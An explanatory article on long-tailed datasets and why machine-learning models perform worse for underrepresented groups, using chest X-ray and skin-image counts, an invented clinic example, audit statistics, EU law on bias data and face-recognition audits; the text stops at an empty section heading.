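# Long-tailed data and why machine-learning models serve underrepresented groups badly

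## Long-tailed data and the people in the tail

A dataset has a long-tailed distribution when a few categories (the head) hold most of its examples and many others (the tail) hold very few each. Medical images sorted by disease tend to be long-tailed, as do web pages sorted by language and speech recordings sorted by accent. Machine-learning models, which learn tasks from examples, often make more mistakes on categories in the tail. When the categories are kinds of people, or conditions that mostly affect certain people, those mistakes repeatedly affect the same patients or speakers.

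The term "long-tailed" comes from business. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, trace its popularity to Chris Anderson's book *The Long Tail*, about sellers who earn as much from a vast number of niche products as from a few bestsellers. Their definition for machine learning requires many rare categories that matter a good deal in combination, even though each one is small. A dataset with one common category and one rare one is imbalanced, but hardly long-tailed.

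### The counts in one dataset

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its labels come from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for fourteen findings. The counts are from *ChestX-ray8* (2017), the paper that describes the collection. An X-ray can show several findings, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Label | X-rays | Share of all X-rays |
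|---|---|---|
| No finding | 60,412 | 53.9% |
| Infiltration | 19,871 | 17.7% |
| Effusion | 13,307 | 11.9% |
| Atelectasis | 11,535 | 10.3% |
| Nodule | 6,323 | 5.6% |
| Mass | 5,746 | 5.1% |
| Pneumothorax | 5,298 | 4.7% |
| Consolidation | 4,667 | 4.2% |
| Pleural thickening | 3,385 | 3.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2,772 | 2.5% |
| Emphysema | 2,516 | 2.2% |
| Edema | 2,303 | 2.1% |
| Fibrosis | 1,686 | 1.5% |
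| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Hernia | 227 | 0.2% |

The three most common findings account for 55% of all the finding labels, and the six rarest for 13%. A common measure of imbalance, which *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) uses to compare image collections, is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Here that ratio is 19,871 / 227, or about 88. The textbook shape for such a curve is Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common category has 1/k as many examples as the most common one. ChestX-ray14 stays within a factor of two of that prediction as far down as pneumonia, which has 1,353 X-rays against a predicted 1,529, but hernia, the rarest finding, has 227 against a predicted 1,419.

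The cutoff for the tail is a convention. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, a report on a competition for chest X-ray models, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a finding common if it appears in more than 10% of images, medium from 1% to 10%, rare from 0.1% to 1%, and very rare below 0.1%. By this scheme, ChestX-ray14 has three common findings, ten medium ones and one rare one. All six teams they report on for the main task scored lower on rare findings than on common ones. The winner's average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks images with a finding above images without it, was 0.734 for common findings and 0.468 for rare ones. Yet the same team scored 0.826 on very rare findings, while no other team scored above 0.381. Each very rare finding has so few test cases that ranking a single image higher or lower can probably change that score a lot.

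A dataset's labels also tend to leave out much of the real tail. An earlier round of the same competition used 377,110 X-rays with 45 labels, while its organisers' paper, *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct findings that a radiologist might report. The organisers added new findings only where the data held enough cases for a reliable test, which is sensible but leaves most of the tail unlabelled. Published dermatology cases give some idea of how long such a tail can be. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) gathers 6,354 of them, covering 2,101 skin conditions. The most common, basal cell carcinoma, appears 86 times, and 1,277 conditions appear only once. Doctors publish case reports largely because a case is unusual, so the distribution among a clinic's patients would be less extreme.

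### Rare classes, rare groups, rare cells

A class is one of the answers a model can give, such as "hernia" or "no hernia". A group is a set of people or inputs that share a trait, such as skin tone, sex or dialect, whether or not the model is given that trait. A cell is one class within one group, such as ill patients in group B. Any of these can be rare, and people often confuse them.

Fitzpatrick17k, a public set of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, has all of them in one place. Its name refers to the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of how skin reacts to sun, running from type I (very fair) to type VI (black). The set covers 114 conditions, with between 53 and 653 images for each according to *CIRCLe* (2022), a paper on classifying skin disease independently of skin colour. Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026), in *LesionTABE*, sort some of the images by diagnosis and skin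 type:

| Skin type | Malignant | Eczema | Psoriasis | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 453 | 96 | 129 | 678 |
| II | 742 | 199 | 250 | 1,191 |
| III | 456 | 97 | 106 | 659 |
| IV | 301 | 76 | 98 | 475 |
| V | 146 | 37 | 67 | 250 |
| VI | 60 | 27 | 24 | 111 |
| All types | 2,158 | 532 | 674 | 3,364 |

Eczema is the smallest class in this table, and type VI is the smallest skin-type group, with 111 of the 3,364 images. Malignant lesions are by far the largest class, but only 60 images in that class show type VI skin. A common class can therefore contain few images of a particular group, and class counts alone don't show this.

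If a class makes up 10% of the data and a group 2%, and the two are unrelated, only 0.2% of the data belongs to both. Dividing the data by age or sex as well makes that share smaller still. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran into this problem when they built a balanced test from ChestX-ray14. They wanted 72 X-rays for every combination of sex, age band, finding and label, but among men aged 80 and over they found five with pneumonia. So they left pneumonia out of the test and merged the oldest patients into a band of everyone over 60. That was reasonable given the data they had, but their test gives no information about pneumonia in old men, who are among the people most at risk from it.

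*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining errors in each cell, meaning each combination of class and patient group, because the dangerous error is a missed case in a particular kind of patient, whom neither class nor group alone identifies. The evidence at that level can be thin. One of the paper's test sets has 1,500 X-rays but only 56 positive cases across five tail classes, and many of its cells contain five cases or fewer.

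Some groups have no name and no label in the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's formal definition of long-tailed data, in which every class is a mixture of subpopulations, a few abundant and most of them rare. These subpopulations need not match any category that people use. One might be images from an unusual camera angle, or cases of a common disease that look atypical.

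### How a group comes to be rare in the data

Sometimes a group is rare in the data because it is rare in the population. Roughly 2–5% of the world's population has type I skin and 15–25% has type V, according to figures in *Fairness is in the details* (2025), a paper on auditing face datasets. A representative sample of the world would therefore include little type I skin. But in the table above, Fitzpatrick17k has 678 images of type I and only 250 of type V. This is partly because skin cancer is much more common in fair skin. Cancer rates don't explain the eczema column, though, where type I also has more images, 96 to 37.

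The remaining possibility is that many such people exist but nobody recorded them. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 public datasets into 1.1 million skin images. Skin types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% in their baseline for patients who visit dermatologists worldwide. Children made up 3.0%, compared with 31.2%. They suggest that children are underrepresented because many archives concentrate on skin cancer and because consent and privacy rules are stricter for children. The skin-type figure is less certain, because a model estimated the skin type for about 97% of the images. However, five dermatologists who checked 150 cases agreed with the model more than with each other, and the estimation errors would have to be very large to account for a gap of 38 percentage points.

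Cleaning a dataset after collection can also remove a larger share of one group than another, even when the cleaning rule never mentions skin tone. The dermatology paper *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates from the part of Fitzpatrick17k that has detailed clinical annotations. Images of dark skin (types V and VI) fell from 424 to 242, a loss of 43%, while images of light skin (types I and II) fell from 1,524 to 1,176, a loss of 23%. Near-duplicates add little information, so the original count of 424 partly overstated how much data there was on dark skin.

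Other filters discard good pictures. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) reports an experiment that needed a clear benign or malignant label for every image. Of the 16,577 photographs, 1,746 met that requirement, and 135 of those show skin types V and VI. Li and colleagues warn that a rare but valid example can look much like a mistake in the data, so a filter for outliers may discard both.

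### From examples to a decision

The rest of this section uses an invented clinic, whose numbers stay the same wherever it appears. The clinic wants a model that flags patients who may have a certain illness so that a doctor can examine them. It has records of 50,000 patients, 49,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, which represents one of the many small groups in a real tail. Group B's allocation, meaning its share of the training set, is 2%. One in ten patients in each group is ill, so there are 4,900 ill patients in A and 100 in B. Although the illness is equally common in both groups, ill B patients make up only 0.2% of the data, about the same share as hernias in ChestX-ray14.

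Each record is one training example, which consists of an input, such as a scan, and a label, "ill" or "healthy". The model is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Its early layers turn the scan into features, numbers that describe what the scan contains. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means "probably ill".

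At first the parameters are arbitrary and so are the scores. A loss function puts a number on how wrong each score is. A common choice takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. An ill patient with a score of 0.9 then costs 0.11, one with a score of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. The computer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. In symbols, as Li and colleagues write it, training looks for

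θ* = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of examples, f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's output on example i, yᵢ for its label and L for the loss. This is average-loss training, the standard procedure, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation. Each patient in the clinic's records counts for 1/50,000 of the average, and group membership appears nowhere in the formula.

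To turn scores into decisions, the clinic picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the model flags every patient whose score is above it. With a lower threshold, the model would flag more people, both ill and healthy.

### What the clinic's average hides

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of ill patients whom the model fails to flag. On new patients in the same proportions as the old ones, the clinic's model misses 10% of ill A patients and 40% of ill B patients. Out of 5,000 ill patients, 4,900 from A and 100 from B, it misses 490 + 40 = 530, so the overall miss rate is 10.6%.

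That number is correct, but the clinic can learn almost nothing about group B from it. It is a weighted average, 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 40%, and B's weight is so small that missing every ill B patient would raise it only to 11.8%.

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group, is meant to catch this, but it can miss the problem if the groups are too coarse. Suppose the clinic's model never flags a healthy patient. Its accuracy is then 99% on A and 96% on B, because B's 900 healthy patients far outnumber the 40 misses, and a worst-group accuracy of 96% sounds fine. Many researchers therefore compute the figure over cells, and in the worst cell, ill B patients, accuracy is 60%. The term can refer to either figure, so readers should check which one a paper reports.

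Formal fairness criteria differ on how equal the miss rates should be. A group's small share of the training data also doesn't explain every gap. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a model's results by age and sex on three X-ray collections. The model did worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who were scarce in the training data. It also did worse on women than on men in all three collections, though the gap was smaller in the two where the numbers of men and women were closer to equal.

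### The order of the work

Someone who has to fix the clinic's model, or decide whether to buy it, first needs to measure each group separately, because the overall 10.6% gives no sign of a problem. The next step is to find the cause. Group B's 40% could result from too few examples to learn B's patterns, from the way average-loss training treats a small group, or from recorded diagnoses that are wrong more often for B. More data would do little about wrong diagnoses if the new ones were wrong in the same way. Once the cause is known, the next thing to look at is the data, either collecting more or choosing better from what already exists, and then the training procedure. Thresholds come last because they work on the scores of a finished model. In practice people repeat the process, starting with the measurements, because any change to the data or the training changes the scores.

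## Measuring the gap between groups

A real clinic would have to estimate its two miss rates, 10% for group A and 40% for group B, from a test set of patients whose true diagnoses it knows and whose records were not used in training. Researchers call such a test an audit. The clinic has to decide which groups to compare, find out who belongs to each, gather enough people in every cell, and report each cell's errors with their uncertainty.

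### Choosing the groups and the errors

An audit can only find gaps between the groups it compares, so it can easily miss small groups. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, audits the face-search software in the UK's Police National Database. It compares Asian, Black and White people because they are the largest groups in the population and in arrest records, which makes sense for a police tool. But 24 of the 401 people in the test described themselves as mixed or other, and the results contain no separate figure for them.

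The auditor also has to choose which error to count. For the clinic it is a missed illness, because a patient the model doesn't flag may go untreated. In face recognition it depends on the task. If a phone fails to match its owner's face with the stored photo, the owner usually only has to try again. But when police compare a face with millions of photos, a false match can put an innocent person on a list of suspects, as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, pointed out when it presented its own large test.

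### Finding out who belongs to each group

Most datasets don't record group membership, so somebody has to add it. The most direct way is to ask people. The National Physical Laboratory used its volunteers' self-reported ethnicity, which is hard to dispute as a measure of ethnicity. However, some people decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer. The categories can also be too coarse. In the police categories, "Asian" covers people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, among others, so a gap that affects only one of these groups would look smaller in the average for the whole category. For a model that examines skin, ethnicity is also a poor substitute for skin tone.

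Using existing records to assign people to groups costs less than collecting new labels, but the records may not identify the group accurately. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks how face-recognition software performs on different groups, sorts people by region of birth, age and sex. It uses region of birth as a proxy for race, so it counts a person of Nigerian descent born in Poland as eastern European. A clinic's records may contain a receptionist's guess at a patient's group, or no entry for patients who rarely visit.

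The remaining option is to have a model infer the group from a photo, a name or an address, as Gröger and colleagues did for the skin type of most images in their atlas. This works badly for small groups, even when the model is good. Suppose the clinic uses a model that guesses correctly for 95% of the people in each group. Of the 1,000 B patients, it labels 950 as B. But it also labels 2,450 of the 49,000 A patients as B, because 5% of a large group is a lot of people. Only 28% of the patients with a B label then belong to B. The ill patients among them are 95 from B and 245 from A, and if the labelling errors have nothing to do with the illness, the measured miss rate is

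(0.40 × 95 + 0.10 × 245) / 340 = 18.4%

The 30-point gap now appears to be only about 8 points, so the clinic might conclude that the model is nearly good enough. The guessed labels can still help the clinic find patients in group B. If it asks everyone labelled B which group they belong to, more than one in four will belong to B, compared with one in 50 of all patients. This would still miss the 5% of B patients labelled A, and the model may do better or worse on them.

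### What EU law allows

Group labels are often sensitive. EU data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, unless a specific exception applies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, at first provided an exception for detecting bias that covered only the developers of high-risk systems. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the legal text with a short introduction, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

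The exception lets an organisation process sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The organisation must limit re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them see it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why other data would not have worked. If the system isn't high-risk, or the organisation only uses a high-risk system, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. In January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test,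 as the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes it.

The ban on sharing could make it harder to measure how well a model serves small groups. On a plain reading, a hospital can't use this exception to send its ethnicity labels to an outside auditor or pool them with another hospital's, though pooling is often the easiest way to gather enough ill patients from a small group. The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat the audit when the model changes. Regulators have had only a few months with the new article and may interpret both conditions less strictly.

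Permission to use the data takes effect well before the duty to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date, replacing 2 August 2026, for the obligations on high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

### How many patients the test needs

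Suppose the clinic does have group labels and draws 5,000 patients at random. About 4,900 come from A and 100 from B, and only 10 of those 100 are ill. The model misses 4 of the 10. The estimated miss rate for B is 40%, which happens to be right, but ten patients are too few to establish it.

A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate. If the clinic repeated the audit many times with new patients and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true miss rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of ill patients and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

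[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.4 and n = 10, this gives 0.428 ± 0.260, or about 17% to 69%, so the model may be missing anywhere from one in six ill B patients to two in three. Textbooks often use a simpler formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), but it is unreliable when there are few cases. If the model had missed none of the ten, the simple formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model were certain never to miss a case, while Wilson's would give 0% to 28%.

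In the same test, the model misses 49 of 490 ill A patients, which gives an interval of 8% to 13% for the miss rate. The two groups' intervals don't overlap, so the clinic has decent evidence that a gap exists but very little idea of its size. The clinic was also a bit lucky to detect the gap. If group B's true miss rate were 40%, about one audit in 22 would find at most one miss among ten ill patients, and the model would appear to serve group B as well as group A, or better.

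To plan a better test, the clinic can turn the simple formula around. For an interval of plus or minus d, it needs

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

ill patients. With p = 0.4 and d = 0.05, n comes to 369. One B patient in ten is ill, so that requires 3,690 B patients, and B makes up 2% of all patients, so it takes 184,500 people drawn at random. The clinic has records of 50,000.

| Ill B patients in the test | Missed | 95% Wilson interval | B patients needed | People needed in a random draw |
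|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17–69% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 28–54% | 500 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 31–50% | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 369 | 148 | 35–45% | 3,690 | 184,500 |

The width of the interval is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many patients. If the clinic has no estimate of the miss rate beforehand, it should plan with p = 0.5, which gives the largest n, 385.

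The test set therefore has to oversample group B, with far more B patients than their 2% share. If the clinic already knows the diagnoses, it can look for 369 ill B patients directly and add healthy ones only to measure false alarms. Oversampling distorts the overall miss rate but not B's, which doesn't depend on how many other people are in the test. With equal numbers of ill patients from A and B, the overall miss rate would be 25%, and the clinic would have to weight the groups by their real shares to get back to 10.6%.

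The clinic has records of only 100 ill B patients and wants to use them for training too. It can use cross-validation, splitting its records into ten parts and training ten models, each tested on the part left out of its training. Every ill B patient is then a test case once, which gives the clinic 100 test cases, as in the third row of the table. To test on more, it needs patients from elsewhere.

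A comparison between groups should count people, not images. A model tends to be right on both scans of one patient or wrong on both, so the second scan adds less information than a scan of somebody new. The National Physical Laboratory's audit of police face search included 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, and 2.7% of them produced a false match. If the searches had been independent, the standard error (how far an estimate typically strays by chance) would have been 0.26 percentage points. The laboratory reports 0.5, probably because the photos came from only 401 people.

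### Crossing two or more traits

These calculations assume that group B is uniform. If the clinic divides B by sex and five age bands into ten equal cells, its random test of 5,000 people contains one ill patient in each. To get 369 ill patients in every cell, it would need 36,900 B patients, which would take a random sample of 1.8 million people.

Auditors still try to measure error rates for combinations of traits, because averages over one trait can hide a gap in a combination of two. Lin, Gupta and Jagadish, in *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*, give an example from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants in the US will reoffend. Its false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were marked as likely to, was 8.8% overall, 9% for men and 7% for women, but 15% for African-American men.

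They also trained their own simple model on the same data. Its false positive rate was 27.6% overall and 96.5% for people aged 25 to 45 with more than three previous offences, so it marked nearly everyone in that group who didn't reoffend as a future offender. Software can search through combinations like these automatically, but the more groups it checks, the more gaps it will find by chance. With 50 groups and no real gaps, testing each one at the usual 5% significance level will produce two or three false alarms on average. An auditor who finds a gap this way should check it on new people before acting on it.

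Lin, Gupta and Jagadish ignore cells with 30 or fewer people, following a rule of thumb from statistics. That cutoff seems fine for a search but is too low for measurement. If a model misses 12 of 30 ill patients, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 25% to 58%.

### What audits of face recognition have found

The best-known audit of crossed traits is *Gender Shades* (2018) by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces into lighter (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and darker (types IV to VI). The programs were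 right for between 88% and 94% of all faces. The highest error rate of any program was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the Wilson interval for the 34.7% figure is roughly 29% to 41%, still far above 0.8%. The companies have since released improved versions, so the 2018 figures are out of date. The audit covered only guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who the person is.

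NIST runs the largest tests of face recognition, and its 2019 study used 18.27 million images. The study found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. In tests of high-quality photos, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people. In its continuing tests, NIST sets each program's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match, then calculates the false match rate for each of 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes). It can measure such small rates because each photo can be compared with many others, so 1,000 people yield 499,500 pairs. The pairs overlap, though, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

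NIST suggests different causes for the two errors. False negatives depend heavily on photo quality, and a camera that underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong height can create a gap even when the software is not at fault. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photos are good, which NIST says can happen when a group is underrepresented in the training images. Some software has improved a lot in NIST's results, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that differences between groups remain in the latest round.

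The UK police audit is smaller, but it tested software in actual use. The Home Office, which provides the system, reports in its *Summary* (2025) that police run around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory tested the program, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, on photos of 401 people, most of them from acting agencies and the rest police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photos, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The program returns the photos whose similarity score is above a threshold. The table shows how often searches returned a false match for people who weren't in the database, at a threshold of 0.8, and a correct match for people who were, at 0.9.

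| Group | People | False match at 0.8 (standard error) | Correct match at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% (0.9) | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% (2.2) | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% (2.6) | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% (0.3) | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% (0.1) | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% (0.0) | 90.5% |

Black people as a whole had a false match rate of 5.5%, and women as a whole 3.8%. Neither figure comes close to the 9.9% for Black women, and the 5.5% is far too high for Black men. White people had a rate of 0.04%, which probably comes from a single false match, so the ratio between the groups is very uncertain even though the gap is plain. The worst-served cell also changes with the error. Black men had few false matches at 0.8, but at 0.9 the program failed to find them more often than anyone else. (The difference between Black men and Black women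 there just missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051.)

Who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results to match arrest numbers, using a lower threshold of 0.7. Black women then made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates but only about 1% of the arrests it used. White men made up 29% of the false candidates and 69% of the arrests.

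The Home Office argues that human checks protect people from these errors, since a trained operator and an investigating officer must review every match. The laboratory tested only the software, so its audit can't confirm this. Wrongful arrests in the US give some reason for doubt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases by March 2026 that followed face-recognition errors, mostly involving Black people, and attributes them in large part to how people used the software. Nine cases are little evidence of how often the checks fail, because nobody knows how many errors the checks caught.

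An audit also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The UK's privacy regulator learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The software was also old, and later versions from the same company did clearly better on NIST's demographic test, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

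The Home Office has since bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new program made no errors on the same 401 people at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Outside that range, gaps reappeared. At a stricter threshold of 7727, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

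This is a large improvement, but zero errors in a small group don't prove a rate of zero. The test included 60 Black women, and no false matches among 60 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Even if their nearly 600 searches were all independent, the upper limit would be about 0.7%. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives the program many more chances to find a lookalike. In a later audit, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory assumes that the false match rate grows in proportion to the number of photos while the rate is small. If the same holds here, a rate of 0.01%, which the test would almost certainly miss, could become 1% in use. (NIST notes that some search programs don't follow this rule.) The test also used mostly good photos, while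 police often search with stills from security cameras.

The 2026 audit of software that scans crowds for wanted people shows a problem with how auditors judge fairness. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. At a threshold of 55, only three of the 401 people set off a false alert, which is too few to test for differences, so the software passed. At 50, there were more false alerts and the differences were significant, and the software failed with a watchlist of 18,000 photos.

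Under a rule like this, a smaller test is easier to pass. The clinic's model misses 40% of ill B patients, but a test with ten of them will show three or fewer misses 38% of the time. Three misses in ten aren't significantly more than group A's 10% at the usual 5% level, because a model with A's miss rate would miss three or more about 7% of the time. So more than a third of such audits would pass a model that misses ill B patients four times as often as ill A patients. The interval around three misses in ten runs from 11% to 60%, so reporting it would at least show the clinic that B's miss rate is still very uncertain.

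## How too few examples leave a group's patterns unlearned

If a larger audit confirms the gap between the clinic's two miss rates, an obvious possible cause is the training data, in which only 1,000 of the 50,000 patients come from group B. The less a model can learn about group B from patients in group A, the more harm this small share does.

### An error law for groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the expected loss for a group g with a simple formula:

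loss_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number across all groups. The first term is the error from patterns a model can learn only from the group's own examples, such as a sign of illness that looks different in B. The second is the error from patterns it can learn from any group's examples, such as the general anatomy of a chest. The third, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data there is, for example because some illnesses leave no trace on a scan. The constants σ_g and τ_g set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly those terms shrink as data is added.

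If the clinic trained a separate model for each group, τ would be zero and B's model would learn only from B's 1,000 patients. If the groups didn't differ in ways that mattered for the diagnosis, σ would be zero, and an extra A patient would help B as much as an extra B patient.

Most real cases fall somewhere between the two, and Rolf and colleagues work one out exactly. Imagine that the clinic predicts blood pressure from d measurements. Each measurement has the same effect in both groups (a shared slope), but blood pressure in B is higher by a fixed amount (a separate intercept). With ordinary least squares, the expected squared error for group g is

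σ²(1 + 1/n_g + O(d/n))

where σ² is now the variance of the random noise in blood pressure. The 1 is the noise itself, which nobody can predict. The 1/n_g appears because the model has to estimate the group's intercept from that group's patients alone, and an average over n_g noisy values has a variance of σ²/n_g. The last part, roughly d/n, is the cost of estimating the slopes, to which both groups contribute.

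With the clinic's numbers and 100 measurements, estimating the intercept adds 0.1% to B's error and 0.002% to A's, and estimating the shared slopes adds about 0.2% to both. B therefore loses almost no accuracy, even though it makes up only 2% of the data. But if the measurements had different effects in B, the model would need to learn all 100 slopes from B's 1,000 patients, which would add about 10% to B's error. A small share of the data therefore hurts a group mainly when the group differs from the rest in many ways.

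### What the fitted exponents imply

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets by training models on many subsets with different numbers of examples from each group. In one task, a network decided whether the thing in a small photo moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. The fitted exponent p for animals was 0.47, and the second term was practically zero, so vehicle pictures did almost nothing to reduce the error on animals. On the fitted curve, the error on animals is about 14% with 1,000 animal pictures and about 5% with 10,000. In another task, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, p was only 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over.

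Halving the first term takes 2^(1/p) times as much data from the group. That is 4.4 times as much at p = 0.47 and 32 times as much at p = 0.20. The clinic would need about 4,400 B patients in the first case and 32,000 in the second. If it recruited patients at random, it would have to recruit about 220,000 people in the first case and 1.6 million in the second.

These figures are rough, because such fits are unstable. The lesion dataset had only 4,092 images of patients aged 55 and over, so a 32-fold increase goes far beyond the data used to fit the curve. For reviews of fantasy books, the fitted σ was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69, and p was 0.02. With p that small, the term is almost constant, so the fit doesn't show whether more fantasy reviews would eventually help. Rolf and colleagues also used the law to choose how to split a new sample of 40,000 reviews between two genres.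 Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

The law also assumes that data from other groups never does harm. In the skin lesion collection, 7,401 of 16,965 training images came from one study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one.)

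### Subpopulations seen once

A group such as B contains patients with common forms of the illness and others with unusual forms, some of which appear once in the records or not at all. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats each class as a mixture of common and rare subpopulations and asks what a learner should do with cases it has seen only once.

Suppose the clinic's records contain one ill patient whose scan looks like no other. The patient may have a rare form of the illness that affects one patient in 50,000, in which case a model that learns from this scan will also get later patients with that form right. Or the scan may be a one-off, such as a faulty image, and learning from it will help nobody. The model can't tell the two apart from a single example, because both kinds appear exactly once. If it ignores the scan, it may get every later patient with the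 rare form wrong, while fitting a one-off does very little harm. So a model has to fit both kinds to reach the lowest error.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If the records contain only one patient of a kind, and the recorded diagnosis is more likely to be right than wrong, the best policy is to fit it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. When the records contain many similar patients, their diagnoses reveal a mistaken one, and fitting it can do harm.

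Feldman calls this kind of fitting memorisation and gives it a score. For a training example i,

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained on all the data) − P(correct on i, trained on all the data except i)

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If models get a scan right 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 15% of the time when they haven't, its score is 0.80. Most scans score near zero, because the other patients already teach the model how to classify them.

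Not memorising adds more error when more of the population is rare. In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 kinds of item, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and the learner is trained on a sample of 50,000. About 17% of the sampled items appear only once. Their average true frequency is 0.47 in 50,000, so each one the learner fails to fit adds, on average, at least that much to its error. Multiplying 17% by 0.47 gives 8 percentage points of extra error. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the extra error to about 7 points. Even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new items wrong, since the sample leaves many kinds out, and a learner that doesn't memorise gets about 22% wrong. If all the once-seen items were as rare as the rarest kind, at 0.09 in 50,000, the extra error would be little more than 1 point.

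Feldman's learner has only the sample, but in practice there may be more information. Li and colleagues point to tests that might tell a valid rare example from an outlier. Different models should agree more on the valid example, and small deliberate changes to the image should affect it less. The clinic could also ask a doctor to look at the strange scan again.

### Testing the theory

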